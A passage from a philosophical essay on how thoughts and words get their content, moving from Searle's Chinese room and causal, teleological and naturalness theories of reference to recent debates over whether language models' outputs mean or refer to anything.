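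In 1980 Fodor made a different objection. He agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain isn't sufficient for having the brain's beliefs. But he thought that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs about it. Connections that run through a man sitting in the robot's head are not the right ones, and Searle was wrong to infer from this that no others would work. (By 1991 Fodor was using the man's interference to deny that the room runs the brain's program at all.)

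Fodor is right that one bad connection doesn't show that all connections are bad. But he admitted that we don't know which ones are right, and it isn't obvious why a connection that runs through the man is a bad one. If he follows the rules reliably, a hamburger in front of the camera will still produce the symbol that usually goes with hamburgers, and a salad would have produced a different one. A causal theorist could therefore set aside Fodor's objection and say that the robot has thoughts about hamburgers even though the man inside it doesn't.

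Searle admitted that we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would see it as an "ingenious mechanical dummy" once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. We might well react this way, but that wouldn't show that the robot's states aren't about anything. To show that, we need an account of how causes give a state its content.

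### Causes and mistakes

According to a *causal theory of content*, a symbol is about kiwis if kiwis cause it in the right way. This rules out the moon as the symbol's meaning, because the moon has very little to do with when anybody thinks about kiwis. It also makes content independent of interpreters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a photo of Alan Turing is of Turing even if somebody thinks it shows someone else. Dretske developed the idea in terms of information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them, and a state of a brain or a computer can carry information in the same way.

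But if information alone settles content, thoughts can't be mistaken. Suppose a woman reliably thinks "kiwi" when she sees either a kiwi or a hedgehog at dusk. If the content of her thought is whatever it reliably correlates with, it means "kiwi or hedgehog at dusk", and she is right even when she sees a hedgehog. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

To solve this, Fodor proposed in the late 1980s that one connection depends on the other. Hedgehogs make her think "kiwi" only because kiwis do and hedgehogs look a bit like them. If kiwis stopped causing the thought, hedgehogs would stop too, but she could learn to recognise hedgehogs without losing her ability to recognise kiwis. The thought is therefore about kiwis. This gives the right answer here, but we may know which connection depends on which only because we already know what she means.

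Dretske argued that a state's content depends on its history, especially on learning. Roughly, if someone learned to use a symbol because it indicated kiwis, then it is about kiwis, and using it for a hedgehog later is a mistake. He inferred that most machines have no thoughts. On his view, an adding machine doesn't add; we add, using the machine to help. Its states are like counterfeit money, which lacks the right origin however perfect it looks. But his theory apparently allows an artificial system to acquire real thoughts by learning.

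Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describe a choice between basing content on history and basing it on dispositions. Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact copy of himself formed by chance in a swamp. If content requires actual causal links with things in the past, Swampman's first thoughts are about nothing. If it requires only that he *would* think "dog" if he met a dog, as Fodor preferred, he has thoughts from the start. But dispositions give the wrong result on Twin Earth. Someone from Earth would call XYZ "water", and his twin would say the same of H2O, so only their histories, not their dispositions, distinguish the two liquids.

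If a word's causes settle its content, we have to say which cause counts. A use of the word "gold" has many causes, including the metal, the jeweller's shop where the speaker saw it and the chemistry textbook she read at school. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* argues, following Putnam's later work, that the relevant cause is the metal because she wants to refer to the metal. But a want has content too. If we need the want to explain what "gold" means, we haven't explained how content arises from things that lack content.

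The same paper presents this as a dilemma for computationalists. Either the mind's symbols have meaning from the beginning, in which case the meaning must be innate, or they start out meaningless, in which case a child has no attention, interests or intentions with which to attach them to anything. The argument underestimates what learning can do without intentions. Simple conditioning, for example, strengthens a connection between two states when one regularly follows the other, without anything intending it. It is harder to say whether conditioning can also single out the metal rather than the shop.

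### A frog and a fly

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed in 1984 that biological functions determine which relation to the world gives a symbol its content. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump blood, because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive. Theories that explain content in terms of such functions are called *teleological*.

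A frog flicks its tongue at flies, but it also snaps at lead pellets. The brain signal that triggers the tongue correlates reliably with small, dark, moving things. If the signal is about whatever it correlates with, the frog makes no mistake when it swallows a pellet. Millikan looked at what uses the signal rather than what causes it. The tongue and stomach helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the small dark thing was food, so on her account the signal means that there is food here, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

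Fodor objected that natural selection can't distinguish snapping at flies from snapping at small dark things. Nearly all the small dark things in the ancestral pond were flies, so a frog that snapped at either did equally well. Millikan has a good answer. Frogs in a pond full of small dark pellets would have starved, so snapping worked because flies are food, not because they are dark.

Her answer doesn't settle whether the signal means "fly", "insect" or "frog food", since all of these fed the frog. But frogs probably don't have thoughts that definite, so a theory of content doesn't need to choose one. It's less clear that a theory can leave people's thoughts this indefinite. When a hunter's ancestors ate a rabbit, they also ate its parts, so we can't tell whether the hunter's thought is about the rabbit or its parts by asking which was nourishing.

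### Fodor's test for rabbits

Quine's problem arises for every theory of this kind. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a thought that carries information about rabbits also carries information about their undetached parts.

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor proposed a solution: we should also consider which combinations of predicates a speaker accepts. His example was triangles, but Brook and Stainton use rabbits. We can ask the speaker whether anything is both a rabbit and the front half of a rabbit. If her words mean what ours do, she should always say no, since no whole rabbit is a front half. But if by "rabbit" she means an undetached rabbit part, and by "front half of a rabbit" an undetached part of a front half, she should sometimes say yes, because an ear is both. So if she always says no, we can rule out the interpretation in terms of parts.

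The philosopher Greg Ray published three counterexamples to Fodor's proposal in 1997. Wakefield thought the proposal could survive them if it was mainly about Mentalese, the language in which Fodor believed we think. But he still rejected it, partly because it assumes without justification that a language's predicates are homogeneous. Presumably this means that if one predicate applies to parts of things, the others do too.

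We can construct a counterexample that exploits this assumption, although neither Wakefield nor Ray gave it. We call all of a rabbit except its tail the rabbit's *bulk*. We then reinterpret the speaker's language by swapping each rabbit with its bulk and leaving everything else unchanged.

| "Rabbit" applies to | "Front half of a rabbit" applies to | Can anything be both? | Does it fit a speaker who always says no? |
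|---|---|---|---|
| rabbits | front halves of rabbits | no | yes |
| undetached rabbit parts | undetached parts of front halves | yes, for example an ear | no |
| rabbit bulks | front halves of rabbits | no | yes |

The interpretation in the last row passes Fodor's test, because a bulk is no more a front half than a rabbit is. It also fits the information the speaker's thoughts carry, since there is a bulk wherever there is a rabbit. Cutting off the tail would still leave both a rabbit and a bulk, because the bulk would then be the whole animal.

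Fodor could ask the speaker further questions, such as whether anything is both a rabbit and a bulk. She will say no. But under the swap her word "bulk" applies to rabbits, and no bulk of a rabbit with a tail is a whole rabbit, so her answer fits the new interpretation too. Because the swap never maps two things to the same thing, two predicates that never applied to the same thing still don't after it. Fodor therefore can't detect the swap with any question about compatibility.

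Wakefield also criticised Fodor for relying on joining predicates to resolve ambiguity. One problem is that we need to know which of the speaker's symbols means "and". Someone can keep the interpretation in terms of parts by saying that the symbol means something stricter, just as Quine's linguist could adjust her translation of "is the same as".

Brook and Stainton raise a different objection. They point out that the expressions "rabbit" and "instance of rabbithood" also differ in the inferences people draw from them, so we need to know why some differences in inference correspond to a difference between wholes and parts and others don't. They suspect that Fodor has found only a difference in syntax, with nothing to ensure that it matches the difference in meaning. If they are right, his account has the same problem as conceptual-role semantics.

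They suggest that Fodor should pay more attention to causes. Rabbits and rabbit parts always occur together but have different causal powers. This seems to work for ears, which can't hop across a field. It works less well for bulks, which hop, eat lettuce and reflect almost exactly the light that rabbits do. If someone sees only a white tail vanishing into a hedge, we can say that the bulk didn't cause her thought. But only the surface of the tail reflected the light, so we would still need a reason to say that the *rabbit* caused it.

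### Meanings that nature favours

David Lewis suggested in the 1980s that some things are better candidates than others for what a word means, because properties differ in how *natural* they are. Things that share a natural property, such as a certain electric charge, really resemble one another, while things that are either green and examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before then, needn't. According to Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best combines fitting what speakers say and do with assigning natural properties to their words.

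This gives plausible answers to many of the earlier puzzles. Plus is more natural than quus, which changes arbitrarily at 57. A rabbit is more natural than a bulk because it has a clear boundary where its fur meets the air, while the bulk's boundary is arbitrary. Other cases are less clear. Lewis believed that things last through time by having a series of stages, so it isn't obvious that he should consider rabbits more natural than rabbit stages.

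Putnam replied that any such proposal only adds another sentence to our theory. If we say that "rabbit" refers to whatever causes it, or to the most natural candidate, he could reinterpret "causes" and "natural" along with everything else. Lewis answered that naturalness itself limits what our words refer to, whatever we say about it. This seems right, and defenders of causal theories can say the same about causation, since the customer is affected by the hamburger itself, not by her theory about hamburgers.

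It is harder to say why reference should favour natural properties. Lewis's main reason was that our words have fairly definite referents, and that use alone can't explain this. But then we can't use naturalness to show that our thoughts are determinate, because the argument for naturalness already assumes that they are.

Computationalists might find Lewis's proposal especially attractive because it doesn't require the machine to have any contact with the world. Rabbits are just as natural a kind if the machine can't perceive them, so perhaps a rich enough program could refer to them without eyes. At best, this would work only for general terms. If customers at two tables have identical hamburgers, neither hamburger is a more natural thing to think about. One customer is thinking about the hamburger in front of her because it's the one she can see and smell, and no program could supply that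 perceptual link.

### What a successful robot would prove

The causal theories can explain why the customer is thinking about a hamburger rather than the moon, but none clearly explains why she is thinking about a whole hamburger rather than an undetached part of one. The same problem arises for robots and people, so it is no reason to treat them differently.

Suppose one of these theories is broadly right. We could take the computer out of a robot that works in a restaurant and connect it to a simulated restaurant that sends it the same signals. It would run the same program and go through the same states, but hamburgers would no longer affect it. According to a causal theory, its states would no longer be about hamburgers, so the program doesn't determine what the robot is thinking about.

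A computationalist might answer that the camera and the hamburgers are part of the computation. Computation can be defined that way, but then two machines running the same program, in the ordinary sense, could perform different computations. Searle objected in 1980 to a similar move, which redefined strong AI as whatever artificially produces and explains thought. He said this trivialised a thesis that had been interesting because it was precise. The amended claim about robots, that a program together with causal links of a certain kind is enough for understanding, isn't trivial. But it differs from strong AI as Searle defined it, which is false if understanding needs anything besides the right program.

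Fodor accepted that computational facts about a thinker don't guarantee what her thoughts are about. Brook and Stainton quote his 1994 reaction to the demand for such a guarantee: "It's as though one's having ears should somehow guarantee that one has siblings." He thought psychology needs only a reliable match between computation and content. Similarly, we can usually identify dollar bills by their looks because the police keep forgeries rare, even though looking like a dollar bill doesn't make something one. Fodor therefore gave up the view that content consists in computation, but he still held that thinking is computation and remained the best-known defender of the computational mind.

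Several of Searle's other critics take a similar position, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tim Crane wrote in *The Mechanical Mind* that the room might begin to acquire meaning if the outside world affected it, and that this "concedes that thinking cannot be simply symbol manipulation." Georges Rey holds that a person's states get their meaning from both their computational organisation and their causal relations to the world. He sketches a "modest mind" that could perceive, reason and make decisions on this basis. Stevan Harnad agrees that symbols need grounding in a robot's capacities to sense and act, but by 2012 he thought that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the *feeling* of understanding.

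Rapaport doesn't accept the result, because he counts sensory input as more syntax. Searle agreed that a program isn't enough, but denied that adding cameras and limbs would make any difference. He argued that the operator inside the robot still wouldn't understand Chinese. That doesn't refute a theory on which the robot's thoughts depend on what its symbols are connected to, not on what the operator knows.

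## What language models change in the argument

In 1980 Searle had to ask his readers to imagine a program that answered questions as well as a native speaker, because Schank's programs could only handle simple stories. Today he could point to a *language model*, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2022 such programs could write college-level essays and pass bar exams. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) cites a study by Jones and Bergen as evidence that they can pass the Turing test.

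Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that language models fatally undermine the Chinese room argument. But their success alone can't do this, because Searle granted that the room's answers would be perfect, and neither premise of his narrow argument rules out a program that can hold a conversation. Better models may not end the dispute, since *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces it to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

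Language models bear on the general argument because we can now examine a fluent program instead of imagining one. We can ask whether its contents are purely formal and, if they are, whether its words still get meaning from somewhere.

### Arithmetic in the room

Searle said little about what the rule book would contain. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that someone could ask the room in Chinese for 7,823 + 4,567 or any other sum, so the book must include methods for working out answers, not just a list of questions and answers.

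A language model's method is mostly multiplication and addition. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, describes the main steps, which the operator could carry out by hand:

1. He splits the Chinese text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table. The table gives him a long list of numbers, called a vector.
2. He combines these vectors with one another and with the model's *weights*, which are billions of fixed numbers.
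3. The last calculation gives him a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. He picks one at random, in line with these probabilities.
4. He adds this token to the end of the text and starts again.

As a rule of thumb, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. If the model has 100 billion weights and the operator performs one operation per second without sleeping, a single token takes him

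200,000,000,000 operations ÷ 31,600,000 seconds per year ≈ 6,300 years.

If the question about the burned hamburger is 20 tokens long and the answer is 10, the man in the room will need about 180,000 years, even if he keeps all his intermediate results. Searle suggested in reply to his critics that the man could memorise the program, but just reading the weights, at one per second, would take him over 3,000 years.

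This example shows that a person with enough time could run a language model using only arithmetic, so Searle's story applies to it as much as to Schank's programs. When the operator finally hands out the Chinese for "no", he still won't know that anyone asked about a hamburger. But this isn't new evidence that the model lacks understanding, because anyone who objected to the original story that the operator is only a part of the system, or that his slowness misleads us, can make the same objection here.

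The operator now knows even less than in Searle's version, where he could at least see that he was matching Chinese characters. He now spends nearly all his time calculating with decimals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) note in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans. After the first step, the operator couldn't tell whether he was processing a conversation or a protein.

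This makes the absence of understanding more vivid, but it also makes the operator a less reliable source on what is happening in the system. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) cites research that found patterns inside models corresponding to particular entities and others corresponding to emotions. The operator would perform every multiplication that makes up such a pattern without noticing the pattern, just as someone who inspected a newspaper photograph one dot at a time would never see the face.

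A room that runs a language model has hidden structure, because researchers are still discovering how the weights produce the answers, whereas a room full of baskets and rules may have none. A scientific theory of content, of the kind Wakefield had in mind, would therefore have something to investigate in the language model. The existence of this structure doesn't settle whether any of it amounts to meaning.

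### Are learned weights syntax?

Schank's team wrote the restaurant script themselves, but nobody writes a language model's weights. During training, a computer uses the current weights to calculate the probability of each possible next token from the preceding text. It then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that these vectors are not arbitrary, whereas the symbols in older AI programs typically were. Schank's team could have replaced "hamburger" with "X17" throughout their program without affecting what it did. But a language model won't work well unless its vector for "hamburger" is closer to the one for "sandwich" than to the one for "Tuesday".

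Training may seem to have put some semantics into a language model's weights. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) traces language models to the *distributional hypothesis*, the idea that one can represent a word's meaning by recording where it occurs. Early versions of this approach counted how often a word like "dog" appeared near words like "bark". Grindrod thinks the success of language models partly vindicates the hypothesis.

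But the weights are still syntax in Searle's sense. The operator uses them only as numbers, and no step requires him to know what any word means or how the numbers came about. A record of which words occur together is a record of facts about form, even if it is an excellent guide to meaning. (Linguists use "syntax" for grammar, which is a different matter. When *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) mentions the idea that language models lack even syntax, this doesn't contradict Searle's claim that programs have nothing else.)

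The history of the weights may matter, because people wrote the training text while living among dogs and hamburgers, but this can't save strong AI. Suppose a faulty computer, by an astronomically unlikely accident, fills a disk with the same 100 billion numbers as the trained model's weights. Anyone who loads them will be running the same program. If the trained model's states are about hamburgers because of its training, the accidental copy's states are not, so running the program isn't enough to have states about hamburgers. Supporters of strong AI therefore have to treat the two alike.

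### Bender and Koller's octopus

Much of the recent debate starts from a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They define "form" as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or bytes, and "meaning" as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

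Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus knows no English but is very good at statistics, and after listening for a long time it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It gets through small talk easily. Then the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

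The octopus resembles Searle's operator, except that his answers were perfect and the octopus's eventually fail. Progress in language models therefore weakens the octopus example more. A current model will give plenty of advice about fending off a bear with sticks. It has learned from far more text than the octopus, which had only two people's conversations, but this suggests that the octopus failed because it had too little text, rather than because it had only form. The claim that even a perfect octopus wouldn't mean anything by its answers survives, but it needs an argument that doesn't depend on the octopus's mistakes.

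### Outputs without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer such an argument, and its conclusion is that everything a language model produces is meaningless. It has two premises:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in the window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most of us would say that Sita said something false, so what she meant by "bat" depended on her intention, even though her listeners took her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue that any set of marks belongs to infinitely many possible languages. "Boot", for example, means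 one thing in Toronto and can mean another in London. They conclude that speakers' attitudes have to select the language as well as the meaning of an ambiguous word.

These intentions needn't be conscious. Sita's intention can consist in the fact that her thought about a flying mammal causes her to say "bat".

The first premise seems too strong. An automatic announcement at a railway station that the 9:14 to Leeds will leave from platform 4 is meaningful, and can be false, even if nobody intended to say so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the engineers intended the system to make announcements in English. But the companies that build chatbots also intend them to produce English sentences. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly allows that a model's outputs have meanings and truth-values, which the paper's subtitle associates with "design intention", but it denies that the model's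 uses of names belong to the chains of communication that connect human speakers.

To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" by the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the first step. In the next step, the model adjusts each vector to fit the surrounding words. In Schüle's example, "play" therefore gets different vectors in "the children play" and "theatrical play".

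They also compare Sita with a model. When someone asks her the way to New York University, she thinks of the place, remembers which train goes there and says so. A model only calculates which tokens are likely to come next. But this describes Sita by her thoughts and the model by its arithmetic. If we described Sita by the chemicals that pass between her neurons, that description wouldn't include any thoughts about trains either. Computationalists claim that the right calculations *are* thoughts, so they will say the comparison assumes that computationalism is false. The second premise is close to a denial of strong AI, so it can't be an independent argument for that denial.

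### Quine's problem in a neural network

Several authors have connected Quine's rabbit with neural networks. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, says that if a neuron has the value 0.42, nobody can say what the number means. One could at least ask the programmer what Schank's symbols meant. His other example is a network that was trained to recognise wolves from photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and then classified snowy landscapes as wolves. He compares the network to Quine's linguist, who can't tell what "gavagai" refers to.

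The comparison only partly works. A photograph of a wolf on grass would distinguish wolves from snow, but no photograph could distinguish wolves from undetached wolf parts. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) similarly recasts Quine's thesis as the problem that the same sequence of observations can lead to different representations of the world. This describes a learner with limited evidence, so it is underdetermination rather than Quine's indeterminacy.

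Nobody seems to have applied Wakefield's argument to language models in print, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close. They are replying to Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who suggested that because a model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible, its outputs have a derived meaning, rather as photocopies do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts were otherwise the same as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English and give the same outputs.

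This is in effect the permutation argument applied to training. In English\*, "Lunch is burned" might mean the same thing about the moon as it did under our permuted interpretation, and the same sentences would be true in English\* as in English. The case only has to be possible, though it is hard to see why people would write about the moon so often after visiting restaurants. If it is possible, the weights don't determine whether the model's words are about hamburgers.

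That supports Wakefield's conclusion about programs. It doesn't support the conclusion that the outputs are meaningless, because the two models differ in something besides their weights. One learned from people writing about hamburgers, and the other from people writing about the moon.

### Borrowed words

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word's history of use may be enough for it to refer. Suppose that Luke first reads about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in a very short article, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and he texts this to you. Luke's claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still a claim about Peano. Luke knows nothing that would distinguish Peano from Gödel. He refers to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

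Now suppose that a language model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. Like Luke, it has never met Peano. Bender and Koller treat the training text as bare form, but Mandelkern and Linzen answer that it consists of forms with a history of referring to things. They don't claim to have proved that the model's words refer. They think that depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does and an ant that accidentally traces "Peano" in the sand doesn't.

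Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name also takes an intention. Kripke, whose work the theory of borrowing depends on, said that someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that speakers may need some such intention, but suggest it could be very slight, since children use names successfully without knowing what a linguistic community is. They leave open whether a model could have such an intention.

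If they are right about history, they can answer the indeterminacy argument, at least for the words a model produces. On their view, "hamburger" refers to hamburgers and not the moon because the people who wrote the training text used it for hamburgers. But the model's words would be no more definite than ours, so they would inherit any indeterminacy about whether we mean rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Mandelkern and Linzen add that a model might belong to many communities at once, which could make its reference less determinate than an individual speaker's.

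Mandelkern and Linzen's argument does not affect Searle's original one, though, because they consider whether a model's words refer to anything and set aside whether the model itself does. Searle could say that the words have only derived meaning, as he said of the Chinese symbols in the room.

Grindrod separates the two issues more explicitly. A theory of mental content explains how thoughts come to be about things, and a theory of linguistic content explains the same for words. He thinks it implausible that language models are sources of mental content, but he also thinks it is a mistake to infer that their outputs are meaningless, because words can get their meaning from a language that already exists. He applies, among others, a theory from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished between people who establish and maintain the use of a name, as Peano's friends and family did, and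 people who merely pick it up, as Luke did. On this view, a model can use the name "Peano" meaningfully but can't establish a name for a new baby, as Peano's parents did for him. Grindrod therefore answers the indeterminacy argument much as Mandelkern and Linzen do, but concedes more to Searle.

### Meaning from relations among words

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill took the opposite approach, using conceptual-role semantics to defend the view that model outputs are meaningful. They argued that a model can acquire meanings from the relations among words, without access to what the words are about. Since these relations are in the weights, they are challenging Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics. If they are right, the program itself supplies at least some meaning.

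The best case for it is again a logical word such as "and", which a model can use in all the usual inferences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electronic gate can have the same structure, with high and low voltages in place of truth and falsehood. They argue that this structure means "and" only if what it joins already has a meaning that could be true or false.

This seems right, and the problem is worse for words like "hamburger". A model trained on English\* would have all the same relations among its words. Piantadosi and Hill could say that these relations give "hamburger" a meaning, and that what it refers to is a separate matter. But then "hamburger" would share that meaning with a word for something on the moon. Their reply to Searle's original argument doesn't answer the argument from indeterminacy.

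### Selection by human approval

Coelho Mollo and Millière (first version 2023, final version 2026) distinguish five things that people call "grounding", including links from words to sensations, to other words and to stores of knowledge. They argue that the kind that matters for meaning is *referential* grounding, which connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about. A state is grounded in this way if it carries information about that thing and a selection process gave it the function of carrying that information. This resembles Millikan's account of the frog, except that training replaces evolution.

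Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models meet both conditions. Their main example is training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and a computer adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. If raters prefer true answers about kiwis, the adjustments will favour internal states that carry information about kiwis, because such states lead to true answers. The information reaches the model only through text, but they argue that a model needs neither a camera nor a body.

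Schüle disputes the importance of human feedback, since earlier models showed similar abilities without it. This isn't decisive, because on a theory that appeals to history, two models can have similar abilities and still differ in what their states are about. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some models achieve referential grounding in limited domains without such feedback.

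A more serious difficulty is that raters reward answers they *believe* are true. If most of them think that kiwis can fly, training will favour states that produce that answer. So the states might have the function of tracking raters' opinions instead of facts about kiwis. The frog example raised the same problem, with a lead pellet instead of a plausible mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply as Millikan did, that the states were useful in training mostly because the raters were right. This reply depends on the raters' accuracy, so it works better for well-known facts about kiwis than for obscure ones. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that only referential grounding matters here, but argues that they haven't solved the problem.

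Rhee objects that all these accounts treat reference as a link from one word to one thing. He proposes that reference works through *referential profiles*, which let speakers converge on the same subject. A profile is a structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes. For example, a profile would help a model distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee argues philosophically, drawing on other researchers' findings about the patterns inside models rather than running his own experiment. He considers this evidence indirect and claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference.

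Rhee's proposal may explain how a model *uses* what it inherits from human language. But inside the model, a profile is a pattern of relations, and reassigning what words refer to, as the permutation argument does, leaves such patterns unchanged. The Paris in France and the Paris in Texas would still have different profiles if each word referred to something else. In Rhee's account, the human practice that produced the text connects the profile to the city. So he answers the indeterminacy argument as Mandelkern and Linzen do, by appealing to something outside the program.

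Many current systems also have other links to the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes models that process images, use tools and adjust their behaviour to the results. Such a system is closer to Searle's robot than to his room. A camera that connects the system's word "hamburger" to the hamburger on the table gives us another reason to say the word isn't about the moon, but the camera isn't part of the program either.

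### Public meaning and understanding

Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't addressing whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what successful grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding still matters because we rely on the public meaning of words all the time. If a chatbot outputs that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, it matters whether the output is a false statement about the mushroom or a meaningless string that we read as one. But we could settle this and still know little about whether the chatbot understands what a mushroom is.

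Mandelkern and Linzen end with a story about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside, although he has never seen any of them. If so, lack of contact with the world doesn't prevent a model's words from referring either.

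Most of us would also think that Izzy *understands* some of what he writes. We think so partly because he is a human being with a living brain, who presumably wants to get out, so the same judgment may not apply to the model. The operator in the Chinese room also deals only in text, and his symbols have the same kind of history as Izzy's. The Chinese for "no" means *no* when he hands it through the door, just as it would if a native speaker had written it. If Izzy understands his messages and the operator doesn't understand his, the history of their words can't explain the difference.
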